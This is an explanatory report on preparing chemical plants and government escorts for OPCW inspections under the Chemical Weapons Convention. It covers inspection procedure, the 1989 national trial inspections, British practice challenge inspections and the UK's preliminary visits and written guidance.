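# Mock Inspections and Escort Training for Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections, and What AI Companies Would Need

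## How international inspections of chemical plants are hosted

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they hold. According to the UK National Authority's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, 193 states are members, and Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends the inspectors. Each member state names a national authority, a government office that deals with the OPCW and carries out the treaty at home.

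The treaty covers commercial plants because many industrial chemicals can also be used as weapons or to make them. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which handles industry inspections there, gives examples in its manual for Schedule 2 sites, *化学兵器禁止法 第一種指定物質製造等事業所 実態調査の手引* (2022). Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which industry makes in bulk. Inspectors also visit "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals with equipment that could in principle make listed ones.

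Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to send the OPCW yearly declarations of its relevant chemicals and facilities (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). Companies supply the figures. Inspectors then visit some of the larger sites to check that the declaration is accurate and that nobody is secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals there. The OPCW planned 241 such inspections for each of 2020 and 2021, but the pandemic limited the 2020 total to 82 (OPCW, *Update on the Impact of the Outbreak of the Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)*, 2021).

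The rules depend on the type of site. The figures below come from the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms.

| Kind of site | What opens it to inspection | Minimum notice | Maximum length | Past years checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production | 24 hours before arrival in the country | No limit | Three |
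| Schedule 2 | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours | Three |
| Schedule 3 | More than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | One |
| OCPF | More than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | One |

### From notification to departure

Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) sets out the general rules for inspections. An inspection begins when the OPCW's Director-General notifies the national authority of the site, the type of inspection, the inspectors' names, and the place and time of their arrival. The state has one hour to acknowledge the notice. In Britain, the national authority then telephones the site at once and confirms the details in writing. The site cannot decline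 the inspection, and METI warns Japanese companies that only something like a natural disaster can change the date.

An escort team from the national authority meets the inspectors at the airport and stays with them until the inspection ends. The escorts check the inspectors' passports, their mandate (the Director-General's written instructions for that inspection) and their equipment, which arrives in sealed bags and has to match an approved list. There are usually two to four inspectors, or up to six if they plan to take and test samples. The state has to get them to the plant within 12 hours of their arrival in the country.

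At the plant, a company representative gives the pre-inspection briefing. The treaty caps it at three hours, and the UK National Authority finds that one hour is usually enough. This time does not count towards the 24 or 96 hours that the inspection may last. The briefing covers the site's history and layout, what the plant makes and where, the basis of the declaration, safety rules, and any concerns about commercial secrets. It matters because the inspectors arrive knowing little about the site beyond the declared figures.

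The inspectors may then take a quick tour. Next, they propose an inspection plan and agree on it with the escorts and site staff. At a large site, they sometimes split into two groups.

During the physical inspection, the inspectors walk through the declared plants and other areas, including control rooms, disused buildings, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment facilities and the first-aid room. They ask about the size and material of the reactors, the type of reaction, the ventilation and the gas detectors. Staff can easily misread the purpose of these questions. METI explains that inspectors look at a waste-water plant to find out whether the equipment could support secret production, not whether the discharge meets environmental law. Inspectors are not allowed to operate anything, and they ask site or government staff to take any photographs or samples.

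The records check comes next, and at Schedule 1, 2 and 3 sites its core is a mass balance, a sum that should come out even:

opening stock + production + purchases and imports − consumption − sales and exports − waste and losses = closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, makes 60, sells 48, uses 10 and writes off 1 as waste. Its tank should hold 6 tonnes. If it holds 4, staff have to explain where the other 2 went and show the paperwork. At an OCPF, inspectors only verify the total the plant made in the previous year.

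Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors write up their preliminary findings. The escorts and the site read the draft, correct errors and point out anything commercially sensitive, and then the inspection team's leader and the state's representative sign it. Small discrepancies, such as an outdated company name, are common. An "uncertainty" is far more serious. It is a formal finding that the inspectors could not confirm a required point, for example because records or access were missing. National authorities treat the absence of such findings as a measure of success. However, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which hosts industry inspections in the United States, stresses in its *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* that inspectors give no pass or fail grade. Before the team leaves, British escorts check that it has erased its computer drives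 and is taking no documents without the site's consent. The final report usually follows about two weeks later.

### How much warning a site gets

The treaty guarantees only 48 hours' notice of an inspection at a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours' notice at a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF, but in practice the OPCW now gives about ten days. Spiez Laboratory's course slides, *OPCW Industry Inspections* (2025), tell Swiss companies to expect at least that much for all three kinds of site. The laboratory is run by the government and supplies some of the country's escorts. METI's *化学兵器禁止法の施行状況と動向* (2026), an overview of Japan's chemical weapons law in practice, also puts the notification ten days ahead. The change looks recent, at least for Schedule 2 sites. In 2022 METI was still telling them that notice of a Monday inspection would come around the Wednesday before. Because the extra days are only customary,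 a cautious site would plan for 48 hours.

Even ten days is short for a site that starts from nothing. They contain six to eight working days, and the national authority needs some of those for travel arrangements and for its own checks on the site. The site, meanwhile, has a lot to produce. For a Schedule 2 inspection METI asks for:

- a briefing document in English, with a description of each plant and its equipment;
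- monthly tonnages for every plant and every Schedule 2 chemical over three calendar years and up to the inspection, with production logs to back them;
- a list of all chemicals on the site, laboratory reagents included, with their registry numbers;
- official papers that prove the site's name and address;
- a meeting room for about 20 people and a separate room that the inspectors can lock.

METI expects that a site that starts preparing only after an inspection is announced will not finish in time. It wrote this when sites got about five days' notice. A few more days would certainly help with the briefing and the rooms, but much less with the records, because a site cannot recover the weight of a waste shipment that nobody weighed two years ago. In Britain, a company that fails to keep adequate records can also be prosecuted.

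Staff turnover also makes hosting harder. British Schedule 2 sites receive inspectors every three to four years on average, so the person who handled the last visit may well have left before the next one.

### The escort's two duties

Three groups take part in an inspection. OPCW inspectors decide what they need to see. Plant staff explain the processes, open the doors and fetch the records. An escort team works between the two. In Britain the team usually consists of two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, and in Switzerland of three to five people. *Chemical Weapons Inspection*, by Australia's national authority, the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), describes ASNO officials as intermediaries between the inspectors and the site.

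The legal basis is brief. Part I of the Verification Annex, in the copy that the Federation of American Scientists hosts, defines the "in-country escort" as people whom the inspected state chooses, if it so wishes, to "accompany and assist the inspection team during the in-country period". That period runs from the inspectors' arrival in the country to their departure. Part II fills in the powers and the limits:

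- The state must do everything in its power to bring the team safely to the site and back, through an escort or by other means (paragraph 35).
- Its representatives accompany the inspectors if the state asks for this, but must not delay or hinder them (paragraph 41).
- They may watch everything the inspectors do (paragraph 49).
- Requests to clear up an ambiguity go through them (paragraph 51).

Escorts also sit in on interviews with plant staff and can object that a question is irrelevant. If the inspection team's leader insists that it is relevant, the inspectors submit the question to the state in writing, and they may note any refusal in their report (paragraph 46).

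The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to escort inspectors but does not require them to. Some states have gone further in their own law. Under India's statute, an officer "shall accompany" the inspectors, and the country's national authority, NACWC, says this officer is the treaty's in-country escort.

An escort has to let the inspectors fulfil their mandate while protecting the company. The UK National Authority wants its escorts to satisfy all legitimate requests in full and on time, limit disruption, safeguard confidential information and keep the inspectors within the bounds of the treaty. These aims are usually compatible, since an inspection that goes smoothly is also short.

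An escort's duties to the inspectors and to the company can conflict over confidential information. A company may protect information unrelated to the inspection through managed access, which means agreed ways of showing inspectors only what they need. It might cover a piece of equipment, black out parts of a document, or let the inspectors pick one filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. The UK National Authority warns that routine use of these measures will make inspectors suspicious and lead to more questions. Shielding too much can therefore harm the company as well as the inspection, but shielding too little may reveal a trade secret. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leaves it to the company to say beforehand what counts as a trade secret.

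The escort, however friendly, represents the government and not the company. Spiez Laboratory reminds Swiss firms that when the OPCW comes to their plants, it is inspecting Switzerland as a party to the treaty. The British department that supplies the escorts can also prosecute companies that break the Chemical Weapons Act. A firm with sound records has little to fear from this arrangement, but a firm with bad records can't assume the escort will take its side, because the government has its own reputation to protect.

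### Four kinds of preparation

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to tell member states about its inspectors' qualifications and experience, but sets no matching standard for escorts or plant staff. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) lists ensuring that affected industry is ready to receive inspections as one of a state's obligations, but does not prescribe a method. National authorities rely on written guidance, preparatory visits, mock inspections and courses for escorts, which differ a good deal in what they can test.

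Written guidance, such as the British guide, the American handbook and the Japanese manual, is the cheapest form of preparation and can reach every declared site. A site can work through a checklist and discover that it has no proof of ownership to hand or no lockable room. But because the site assesses itself, a manager who has misunderstood what counts as "processing" a chemical will tick the box in good faith. A document also cannot show whether that manager can answer questions on the subject.

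In a preparatory visit, officials from the national authority check the plant's preparations without anyone playing an inspector. Singapore Customs combines such visits with its licensing checks, and in India an advance team of escorts from NACWC helps the plant prepare its briefing. Visitors can test whether the records exist and add up, whether the tour route makes sense, and whether an outsider can follow the presentation. They cannot easily test how staff behave under pressure, because they have come to help and the site can promise to send a missing file next week, which would be too late for a real inspector with a 24-hour limit.

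A mock inspection is a rehearsal in which people play the inspectors and work through the steps of a real inspection, ideally under its time limits. It can show whether staff can find a three-year-old batch record within an hour, whether the site has enough knowledgeable people to escort two groups at once, and whether the escort and the plant manager give the same answer when someone asks to see behind a locked door. Its value depends heavily on whether the people playing inspectors know what real inspectors ask and are willing to inconvenience the site by persisting. Everyone involved also knows that no findings will go to the OPCW in The Hague. National authorities publish much less about mock inspections than about guidance and visits. The exercises that the UK National Authority mentions, held with the OPCW, rehearsed a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection that one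 state can request because it suspects another of a violation. No challenge inspection has ever taken place.

Escort courses prepare officials for inspections, but not the plants themselves. In 2015 the OPCW reported a course in Qatar for Asian states and another, run with the United Kingdom, for Angola and Myanmar. A course can test whether escorts know their rights under the Verification Annex and can check a mandate or object to a question without causing a dispute. It cannot test a particular site, so a well-trained escort may still arrive at a plant where nobody can find last year's production logs.

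## Trial inspections before the treaty and challenge-inspection exercises

Mock inspections of chemical plants are older than the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the late 1980s, negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 40 states in Geneva, had a draft treaty with detailed rules for inspecting industry but little idea whether the rules would work. In 1988 their committee on chemical weapons proposed that interested countries test the rules at home in "national trial inspections".

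By March 1989 the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had each held a trial inspection, and up to 15 more countries planned to, according to Lewis's New York Times report, *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (1989). Lewis added that the trials would help private companies get used to official inspections. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, saw the trials as a way to prepare states and improve the draft convention. The Conference on Disarmament (1989) published several of the national reports. Most follow a common outline of 25 headings, which makes them fairly easy to compare.

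### Trials at working plants

West Germany held its trial on 9 February 1989 at a plant inside a large chemical works. The plant made about 100 tonnes a year of a simple Schedule 2 chemical and could have made ten times as much. It made the chemical in short runs that added up to a few weeks a year, and made about 30 other products the rest of the time. Such a plant is hard to inspect because the equipment does not show which chemical was made in it the month before.

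A group of government experts played the international inspectors. They sent the firm a questionnaire, visited on 24 January, and agreed with the management on where they would take samples and which documents they could read. On the day of the inspection, five inspectors drew up a mass balance to confirm the declared tonnage. To show that the plant had made no Schedule 1 chemicals, they pooled their samples and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. The management had told them that the samples contained none of these, so any trace would have needed an explanation. They found no sign of Schedule 1 chemicals, and the tonnages matched within measurement error.

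Akzo volunteered its plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, for the American trial, which took place on 21–23 February 1989. The plant made dimethyl methylphosphonate (DMMP), a flame retardant on Schedule 2 that can also be used to make nerve agents. Two of the six inspectors were chemical engineers from Akzo, and the others came from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Defense Department.

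Two of the six worked only on the records. They needed about three hours to trace a year's supply of the main raw material through to products and stocks, and another eight to go through the daily logs of the main reactor. Colleagues spent three more hours on the logs of two neighbouring reactors, to check that nobody had used them to make extra DMMP. Production agreed with the declaration to within 1 per cent. The team found some discrepancies, but they had innocent explanations. One batch had started in one year and finished in the next. The company had worked out its declared capacity from average production rates instead of maximum ones, and its engineering diagrams did not match the equipment on the floor. A rehearsal would let a plant find and fix all of these before a real inspection.

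France's trial inspection in March 1989 included a planned diversion of chemicals for the inspectors to find. The plant made nothing on Schedule 2, so the organisers treated one of its products as if it were listed. Three chemistry specialists played the inspectors for two days, company managers played the national authority, and four monitors helped the inspectors and watched for prying. The plant had diverted a small amount of an intermediate, a chemical made partway through the process. The inspectors noticed, and the plant's representative explained that it had gone into an undeclared sale. The organisers thought this diversion had been relatively easy to spot, and that a plant which diverted chemicals systematically and kept a second set of accounts might have escaped detection.

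The Netherlands inspected the same complex twice. The first time, after several earlier visits and a negotiated agreement, seven inspectors followed a single batch of a Schedule 2 chemical through one reactor. The second time, the team had no agreement or advance information, and it had access to the whole complex, which had more than 100 reactors. The team looked for equipment that could make chemical weapons, such as gas-tight reactors and vessels that resist hydrogen fluoride, and took samples of air and waste water.

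The Dutch team concluded that inspectors could check quickly for most warfare agents, because volatile and very poisonous chemicals need distinctive equipment. They could not do the same for Schedule 2 chemicals or for most of Schedule 3. But the second inspection was only partly a surprise, because the team already knew the site from the first. The organisers acknowledged that they had simulated only some aspects of an unannounced visit.

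| Trial | Inspectors | Time on site | What the organisers advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 5 | 1 day | More time if the inspectors do not already know the plant |
| United States | 6 | 2½ days | At least 6 inspectors, for 3 to 5 days |
| France | 3 | 2 days | 4 inspectors, for 2 days |
| Netherlands, one reactor | 7 | 13 hours | An inspector with accounting experience |
| Netherlands, whole complex | 7 | About 3 hours | A process engineer on the team |

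### Records, secrets and cost

The German organisers argued that significant falsification of records is almost impossible at a large chemical firm because so many documents depend on one another. Purchase receipts have to agree with weight cards, weight cards with storage papers, and storage papers with the batch log. The organisers did not extend this claim to small firms or isolated plants.

The American team was less confident. A plant could run extra batches off the books and log the reactor as idle, and the remaining documents would still agree. The Americans' argument seems stronger, because if a plant buys ten tonnes of raw material and sells the product without recording either, its mass balance will still add up. The team concluded that visits alone could not provide assurance about quantities, and suggested tamper-resistant instruments to monitor the equipment between inspections.

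At another plant, whose records were in Dutch, inspectors wanted to search the computerized stock system for undeclared chemicals. The system used code numbers, so an operator could enter a meaningless code and accurately report the result as "not present". The inspectors could have been sure only by checking the entire warehouse, which they did not have time to do.

Laboratory results often came too late to help. The French plant's laboratory could not fit the samples into its schedule, and the inspectors made do with air samples that an outside laboratory analysed after the inspectors had left. The Dutch team waited a week for the results from its first inspection and could not finish its report on site. During its second inspection, large amounts of acetic acid in a reactor interfered with the team's test for nerve agents.

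The trials went better on confidentiality. The German firm withheld reaction temperatures, pressures and times, and covered the names of suppliers and customers but left the countries of destination visible. The inspectors' working papers stayed locked up at the plant. In France, the inspectors wrote in notebooks with numbered pages, which the plant collected every evening. The inspectors in both trials could still reach a conclusion. But they were officials and engineers from the plant's own country, and most of the French ones were under oath, so companies had more reason to fear inspections under the treaty. Managers at the plant with the Dutch records asked what would stop an inspector from leaving the international organisation and joining a competitor.

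None of the trials disrupted production much. The main burden was on senior staff's time. Akzo put its costs at about $10,000, out of $100,000 for the whole American exercise. In France, plant supervisors spent the equivalent of three months of a manager's work preparing for and hosting a two-day inspection.

### What reached the treaty

Before the trials, the draft treaty already provided for an initial visit to each Schedule 2 site and a written agreement on how inspections there would run. The trials gave negotiators good reason to keep both provisions. The German team said that it had finished in a day only because it had prepared carefully during the initial visit, and the French and American teams reached similar views. The final treaty includes both provisions, as an initial inspection and a "facility agreement". The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*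 (1993), a background paper for the US Congress, listed these agreements among the treaty's protections for companies, along with advance notice and limits on how long an inspection may last.

Some of the recommended numbers are also close to the treaty's. The French organisers recommended 48 hours' notice, which became the minimum for Schedule 2 sites. The Americans recommended three to five days on site, which is close to the maximum for those sites. The treaty's figures may well have had other origins, since dozens of delegations were arguing over the same clauses.

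The clearest sign of a trial inspection's influence on the treaty is a limit on which phosphorus compounds Schedule 2 covers. The reactor that the Dutch inspected was processing triphenylmethylphosphonium bromide, which then fell into a broad Schedule 2 category of phosphorus compounds. The Dutch concluded that it was a very unlikely ingredient for a weapon and that checking it would waste inspectors' time. They proposed limiting the category to chemicals in which the phosphorus atom has one bond to a methyl, ethyl or propyl group and none to any other carbon atom. The treaty's Schedule 2 has the same limit.

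The trials also exposed a disagreement about how much of a site to inspect. The Dutch noticed that "facility" meant a single reactor in one country's trial, a building in another's and an entire complex in a third's. Under the treaty's compromise for Schedule 2 sites, inspectors concentrate on the declared plants but may ask for access to other parts of the site. Negotiators did not apply the American proposal for monitoring instruments to commercial Schedule 2 plants, so the problem of unrecorded production remains.

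### Practice challenge inspections

A challenge inspection starts from an accusation and can go anywhere, including military bases that hold many secrets unrelated to chemicals. In 1988 Britain began rehearsing such inspections at its own military sites. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, the government wanted to test whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security, and to draw lessons for the negotiations in Geneva.

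The first exercise, in October 1988, took two days at an ammunition depot of about 20 square kilometres with more than 200 storage buildings. Four people played the inspectors, one played an observer from the accusing state, and another four received them on behalf of the depot. The inspectors could go wherever they liked and have any case of ammunition opened.

The organisers made the second exercise, in March 1989, more difficult. The depot's staff covered up displays and agreed on tactics with a reception team of eight. Since neither depot held anything secret enough to justify keeping inspectors out, the organisers declared some areas "sensitive" and restricted access to them. The inspectors received only a schematic plan of the site. They were also less trusting, and put seals on all the gates before accepting the hosts' offer of a tour.

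British officials concluded from these two exercises that a depot could ship out a considerable quantity of ammunition within 48 hours, so that much notice might defeat the purpose of an inspection. They also found that five inspectors could not both watch the gates of a large site and search it, but that partial access was often enough to satisfy the inspectors. The treaty reflects the concern about notice. In a challenge inspection, the accused state learns of the request as little as 12 hours before the inspectors land, and within 12 hours of their arrival it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.

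By the end of 1990 Britain had held six practice challenge inspections, some at nuclear weapons sites. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), written by a technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, described what went wrong in the early ones. The hosts conceded access little by little, and the inspectors grew increasingly frustrated, especially when they struggled to get into a building and then found it empty. They became more suspicious and demanded more.

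The British used "random selective access" to protect secrets during inspections. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose 20 per cent of the bunkers to enter. At a site that made nuclear weapons components, they divided the most sensitive building into about 40 zones and again let the inspectors choose 20 per cent. Staff covered secret items in the chosen areas before the inspectors went in. The inspectors decided where to go but never saw enough to work out what the site held in total.

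Cooper went too far in arguing that, because the hosts could not have predicted the choice, it showed that none of the bunkers contained chemical weapons. An inspector who picks 8 zones out of 40 has a four in five chance of missing weapons hidden in a single zone. If the weapons are spread over five zones, the chance of finding some rises to about 69 per cent. Random access can therefore deter a state from hiding a large stock, but it is weak evidence that the state is not hiding a small one.

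Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which governs challenge inspections, nevertheless names random selective access among the methods a host may propose. It also lists removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers, all of which Cooper had described about two years before negotiators finished the text.

Three more countries reported trial challenge inspections to the Conference on Disarmament between March and July 1990: the Federal Republic of Germany in *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990), the German Democratic Republic in *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) and the Czech and Slovak Federal Republic in *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a chemical facility* (1990). Two of these exercises took place at chemical plants, so the method had spread from military bases to industry. Britain followed in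 June 1991 with a report on civil chemical plants, which is listed in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

The exercises continued after the treaty took effect. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists eight countries that had held them: Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. OPCW staff took part in some. All the exercises used teams of about ten people, while a real challenge inspection of a major site could need far more.

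Tucker and 28 experts from eight countries explored the difference by talking through an invented case that called for 30 inspectors. One obstacle in the scenario was that the two airlines that flew to the accused country had only ten free seats per flight. An exercise with a small domestic team would not reveal this kind of problem.

### Cooperative and adversarial rehearsals

In a cooperative rehearsal, everyone wants the inspection to succeed, so the people playing inspectors accept a reasonable explanation and move on. Mock inspectors mostly did this in the national trials of 1989. Today, British officials who visit chemical companies before an inspection take a similarly cooperative approach.

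In an adversarial exercise, the inspectors suspect that the site is hiding something, and the hosts suspect that the inspectors want to learn more than they need to. Suppose the team comes to a locked laboratory. In a cooperative exercise, the plant manager says that it belongs to another project and the team moves on. In an adversarial one, the inspectors ask who can confirm that, why the door has a new lock, and whether one of them may look in from the doorway. The escort then needs to know how much access the site can accept, who can authorize it, and what to offer first. If nobody has settled these questions, that becomes obvious within minutes.

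Cooper mainly advised hosts to decide in advance the least they must hide in each sensitive area and exactly where they will stop making concessions. They can begin with a more restrictive offer. At the workshop that Tucker organised, John Walker of the British Foreign Office gave similar advice based on the British exercises. Walker argued that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Hosts should also admit when they do not know an answer, and find it out instead of guessing.

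Walker notes that inspectors became suspicious when hosts seemed too helpful, because they felt that someone was steering them. An escort has to be open without appearing to stage-manage the visit, and can probably only learn this by practising with sceptical people.

The British exercises did much less to test another kind of hostility, in which the host cheats and tries to get away with it. Their hosts had secrets but no chemical weapons, so the exercises could show whether an innocent host could clear itself, but not whether inspectors would catch a guilty one. The small diversion in the French trial came closest to testing this, but its organisers considered it too easy.

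### Do volunteers prove anything?

An obvious objection to the national trials is that they took place at willing sites under favourable conditions. Akzo volunteered its plant, supplied a third of the inspectors, knew the date three weeks ahead and rearranged production so that it would be making DMMP when the inspectors came. The American organisers left out notification, transport and escort arrangements. The Dutch plant delayed a batch by an hour so that its inspectors could see it start. A company with something to hide would not have helped inspectors in these ways, and probably would not have volunteered.

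The organisers conceded much of this at the time. The French wrote that the atmosphere of a trial "by no means corresponds to that of a real inspection". The Americans warned that without full cooperation, an inspection like theirs might have slowed or even stopped some operations. They said they had meant the exercise to start a process, not to test finished procedures, and that later trials should cover what they had left out and move on to more complex plants. British officials likewise said they could draw no firm conclusions from exercises at two depots that were not particularly sensitive. Their later exercises at nuclear sites were a serious attempt to meet the objection.

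Another reply is that the objection applies much more to the trials' successes than to their failures. We learn little about a company that cheats from the fact that Akzo's books balanced. But if inspectors run out of time, wait a week for laboratory results or cannot search a warehouse when everybody is helping them, they will hardly do better against a host who obstructs them. A rehearsal at a friendly site is therefore a good way to find problems, but it is weak evidence that none remain.

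The objection also matters less if the aim is to prepare companies rather than to prove that inspections catch cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment had this aim in 1993, when it suggested that the US government help chemical companies by testing procedures in mock inspections of commercial plants. Relying on volunteers is still a problem, because firms that offer their plants are likely to have better records and more confident managers than firms that don't.

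## United Kingdom: preliminary visits and written guidance

Britain prepares chemical companies for inspections mainly by visiting some of them in advance and publishing a detailed guide for all. The UK National Authority calls these "preliminary" visits. British guidance mentions practice challenge inspections but no mock inspections to prepare for routine ones.

### Who gets a visit

Officials visit every newly declared Schedule 2 site above the declaration threshold, which is a tenth of the amount that makes a site subject to inspection. They also visit Schedule 3 sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year. They go through the declaration, the stages of an inspection and the company's legal duties with managers and other staff. If necessary, a site can also ask for this visit after the OPCW has announced an inspection and before the inspectors arrive, an option meant particularly for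 OCPFs.

Few companies now get the automatic visits. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), nine organisations made Schedule 2 declarations in 2025 and none made a Schedule 3 declaration, while 66 declared production of unlisted organic chemicals. From 2020 to 2025 the OPCW carried out 23 inspections at British industrial sites, 17 of them at OCPFs, which get a preliminary visit late and only on request.

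There is a reasonable case for putting Schedule 2 sites first. Judging by the annual figures, a site that declares Schedule 2 chemicals is at least twice as likely to be inspected in a given year as one that declares unlisted chemicals (an OCPF), and inspectors will want three years of its records instead of one. But an OCPF has less to demonstrate, so a few days of help cover more of its preparation. At either kind of site, a visit in the week before an inspection cannot help a company that never kept the production figures behind its declaration.

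The rule used to be broader. In *An Inspector Calls!* (2001), the predecessor of today's guide, the Department of Trade and Industry promised visits to all declared sites that could expect an early inspection. The OPCW did not inspect any British OCPF until 2003.

British officials make one other kind of visit that looks more like an inspection. Before they license anyone to hold or make a Schedule 1 chemical, they tour the laboratory with scientists from Porton Down, interview staff, and discuss the intended research and the records the holder must keep. A police adviser reviews security separately. The visit is a real assessment, because the officials can refuse the licence. But the government issued these licences to only 11 organisations in 2025, and no British company makes enough Schedule 1 chemicals to face an OPCW inspection, so the visits prepare almost nobody for an OPCW inspection.

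### Two officials and a chemist

A British escort team includes two officials and a technical adviser from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down, the centre of British research on defence against chemical weapons. At the airport, the team leader opens the inspectors' mandate and checks the Director-General's signature, while the technical adviser and one of the inspectors check the equipment. If the inspectors plan to take samples, their equipment goes straight to the plant and the escorts check it there.

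At the site, the escorts ideally work from a room close to the inspectors'. They ask the inspectors to clarify requests, help staff find the right information and advise on managed access. Staff should also call the team leader, day or night, if they have to enter the inspectors' sealed room because of a fire or security problem.

The UK National Authority does not specify how the officials and the adviser divide the work during the inspection itself. Presumably the officials handle the treaty and the paperwork, while the adviser handles the chemistry. For example, if an inspector asks why a reactor has a glass lining, a plant manager may worry that the answer will reveal the process. An experienced chemist would know that corrosion-resistant equipment matters to inspectors because making some chemical weapons requires it, and could suggest an answer that explains the lining without revealing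 the process.

British escorts also have legal authority. Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the government issues an authorisation for each inspection that describes the area and names the inspectors and the head of the escort team. Escorts can call on the police, who may use reasonable force to help the inspection go ahead. The site can ask an escort for a copy of the authorisation but can't challenge it in court until the inspection is over. Anyone who refuses an escort's request without a reasonable excuse commits an offence.

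It is unclear how the escorts learn this job. Neither the guide nor the recent annual reports describe any training for them, and neither does *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority*, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's one-page account of the office's work. The office helps other countries through "capacity building partnerships", and Britain helped to run the 2015 course for Angola and Myanmar, so it has probably developed some teaching material.

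The armed forces were more open about a similar job. In an answer recorded in Hansard (1990), the defence minister Archie Hamilton described plans for a new unit that would inspect foreign forces and escort foreign inspectors in Britain under other arms control agreements. Its staff would learn to recognise equipment, study the treaty and its protocols, take language courses where necessary and hold practice inspections. Escorts for chemical weapons inspections may well receive similar training, but a company cannot check.

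### The guide as a preparation tool

The UK National Authority advises each site to appoint a liaison officer, who coordinates the preparations and acts as the contact point during the inspection. It also recommends a contingency plan, so that staff know what to expect and can help the inspectors. The guide contains no model plan, but its list of the most important steps could serve as an outline:

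- understand the declaration and check that it is right;
- write the opening briefing;
- make sure that people who know the plants and the records will be available;
- identify confidential information that has nothing to do with the inspection;
- gather the electronic and paper records behind the declaration;
- find documents that prove who owns and operates the site;
- set aside separate rooms for the inspectors and the escorts.

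Nearly all of this can be done before any inspection is announced. The first item is probably the most useful, because someone has to reread figures that a colleague may have submitted a year earlier.

Three checklists follow, one for each type of industrial site. Each lists the documents for the briefing and for the inspection, the areas to open, and the technical facts to have ready. They differ mainly in the records they list.

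| Item on the checklist | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production records | Last three years and the current year to date | Last year | Last year |
| Processing and consumption records | Last three years and the current year to date | No | No |
| Sales records and invoices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Import and export records | Last three years and the current year to date | Last year and the current year to date | No |
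| Raw material purchases, dispatches and downtime | Last year | Last year | Last year |
| Access to product filling areas | Yes | Yes | No |

All three lists include the name and address of the nearest hospital, the qualifications of the site's first-aiders, and the number and size of reactors made of stainless steel or corrosion-resistant materials. A plant that secretly made nerve agents would need unusual reactors, filters and medical supplies, so ordinary answers help to show that a site is not making them. Inspectors can compare the downtime and maintenance records with the reactor logs, which the American team in the 1989 trials worried that a plant could falsify.

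The guide also reproduces the blank form on which inspectors report their preliminary findings at an OCPF. Its main tables have one column for what the site declared and another for what the inspectors verified, with rows for the owner, address, coordinates, number of plants, types of product and the range into which total production falls. Other pages are for listing every record reviewed, building entered and person interviewed.

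A company could use this form to rehearse an inspection. It could give an employee who had no part in the declaration one day to fill in the "verified" column, using only invoices and production logs. An inspector would probably question any row that the employee could not complete or that disagreed with the declaration. The exercise would work less well at a Schedule 2 site, because the form has no section for a mass balance.

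The guide explains how the OPCW grades the discrepancies it finds, which can help a site decide what to fix first. Inspectors record a wrong address or product code as further information to gather, and the site usually corrects it in its next declaration. An undeclared plant or a seriously wrong tonnage becomes an "issue requiring further attention", and the site and the national authority have to correct and resubmit the declaration. The most serious grade is an uncertainty. The OPCW decides the grade in The Hague, although the lead inspector may give an opinion before leaving.

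Sampling takes more space than many sites would expect. The inspectors need about 20 square metres of laboratory on or near the site, with power, water and preferably a fume cupboard, and they may leave their instruments running overnight. One British OCPF inspection in 2024 and another in 2025 included sampling, so a site that prepares only for a tour and a records check runs a small risk of being unprepared.

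*An Inspector Calls!* was much shorter, at seven pages. It already recommended a liaison officer and a contingency plan, and explained what inspectors could ask for, but it had no checklists or report form. It gave more space to facility agreements, and told companies that the government might refund the cost of rooms and other facilities. The government still has the power to reimburse companies, but today's guide doesn't mention it.

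The emphasis has moved from explaining inspections to assembling evidence for them. Experience probably drove the change, since the UK National Authority describes the checklists as the information inspectors request most often. One known failure also suggested that sites needed better evidence. The UK government's *Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2007) records that in 2006 a Schedule 2 site could not show conclusively what had happened to the chemicals it had made. Nobody suspected a diversion to weapons, but the government decided to remind companies of their duties.

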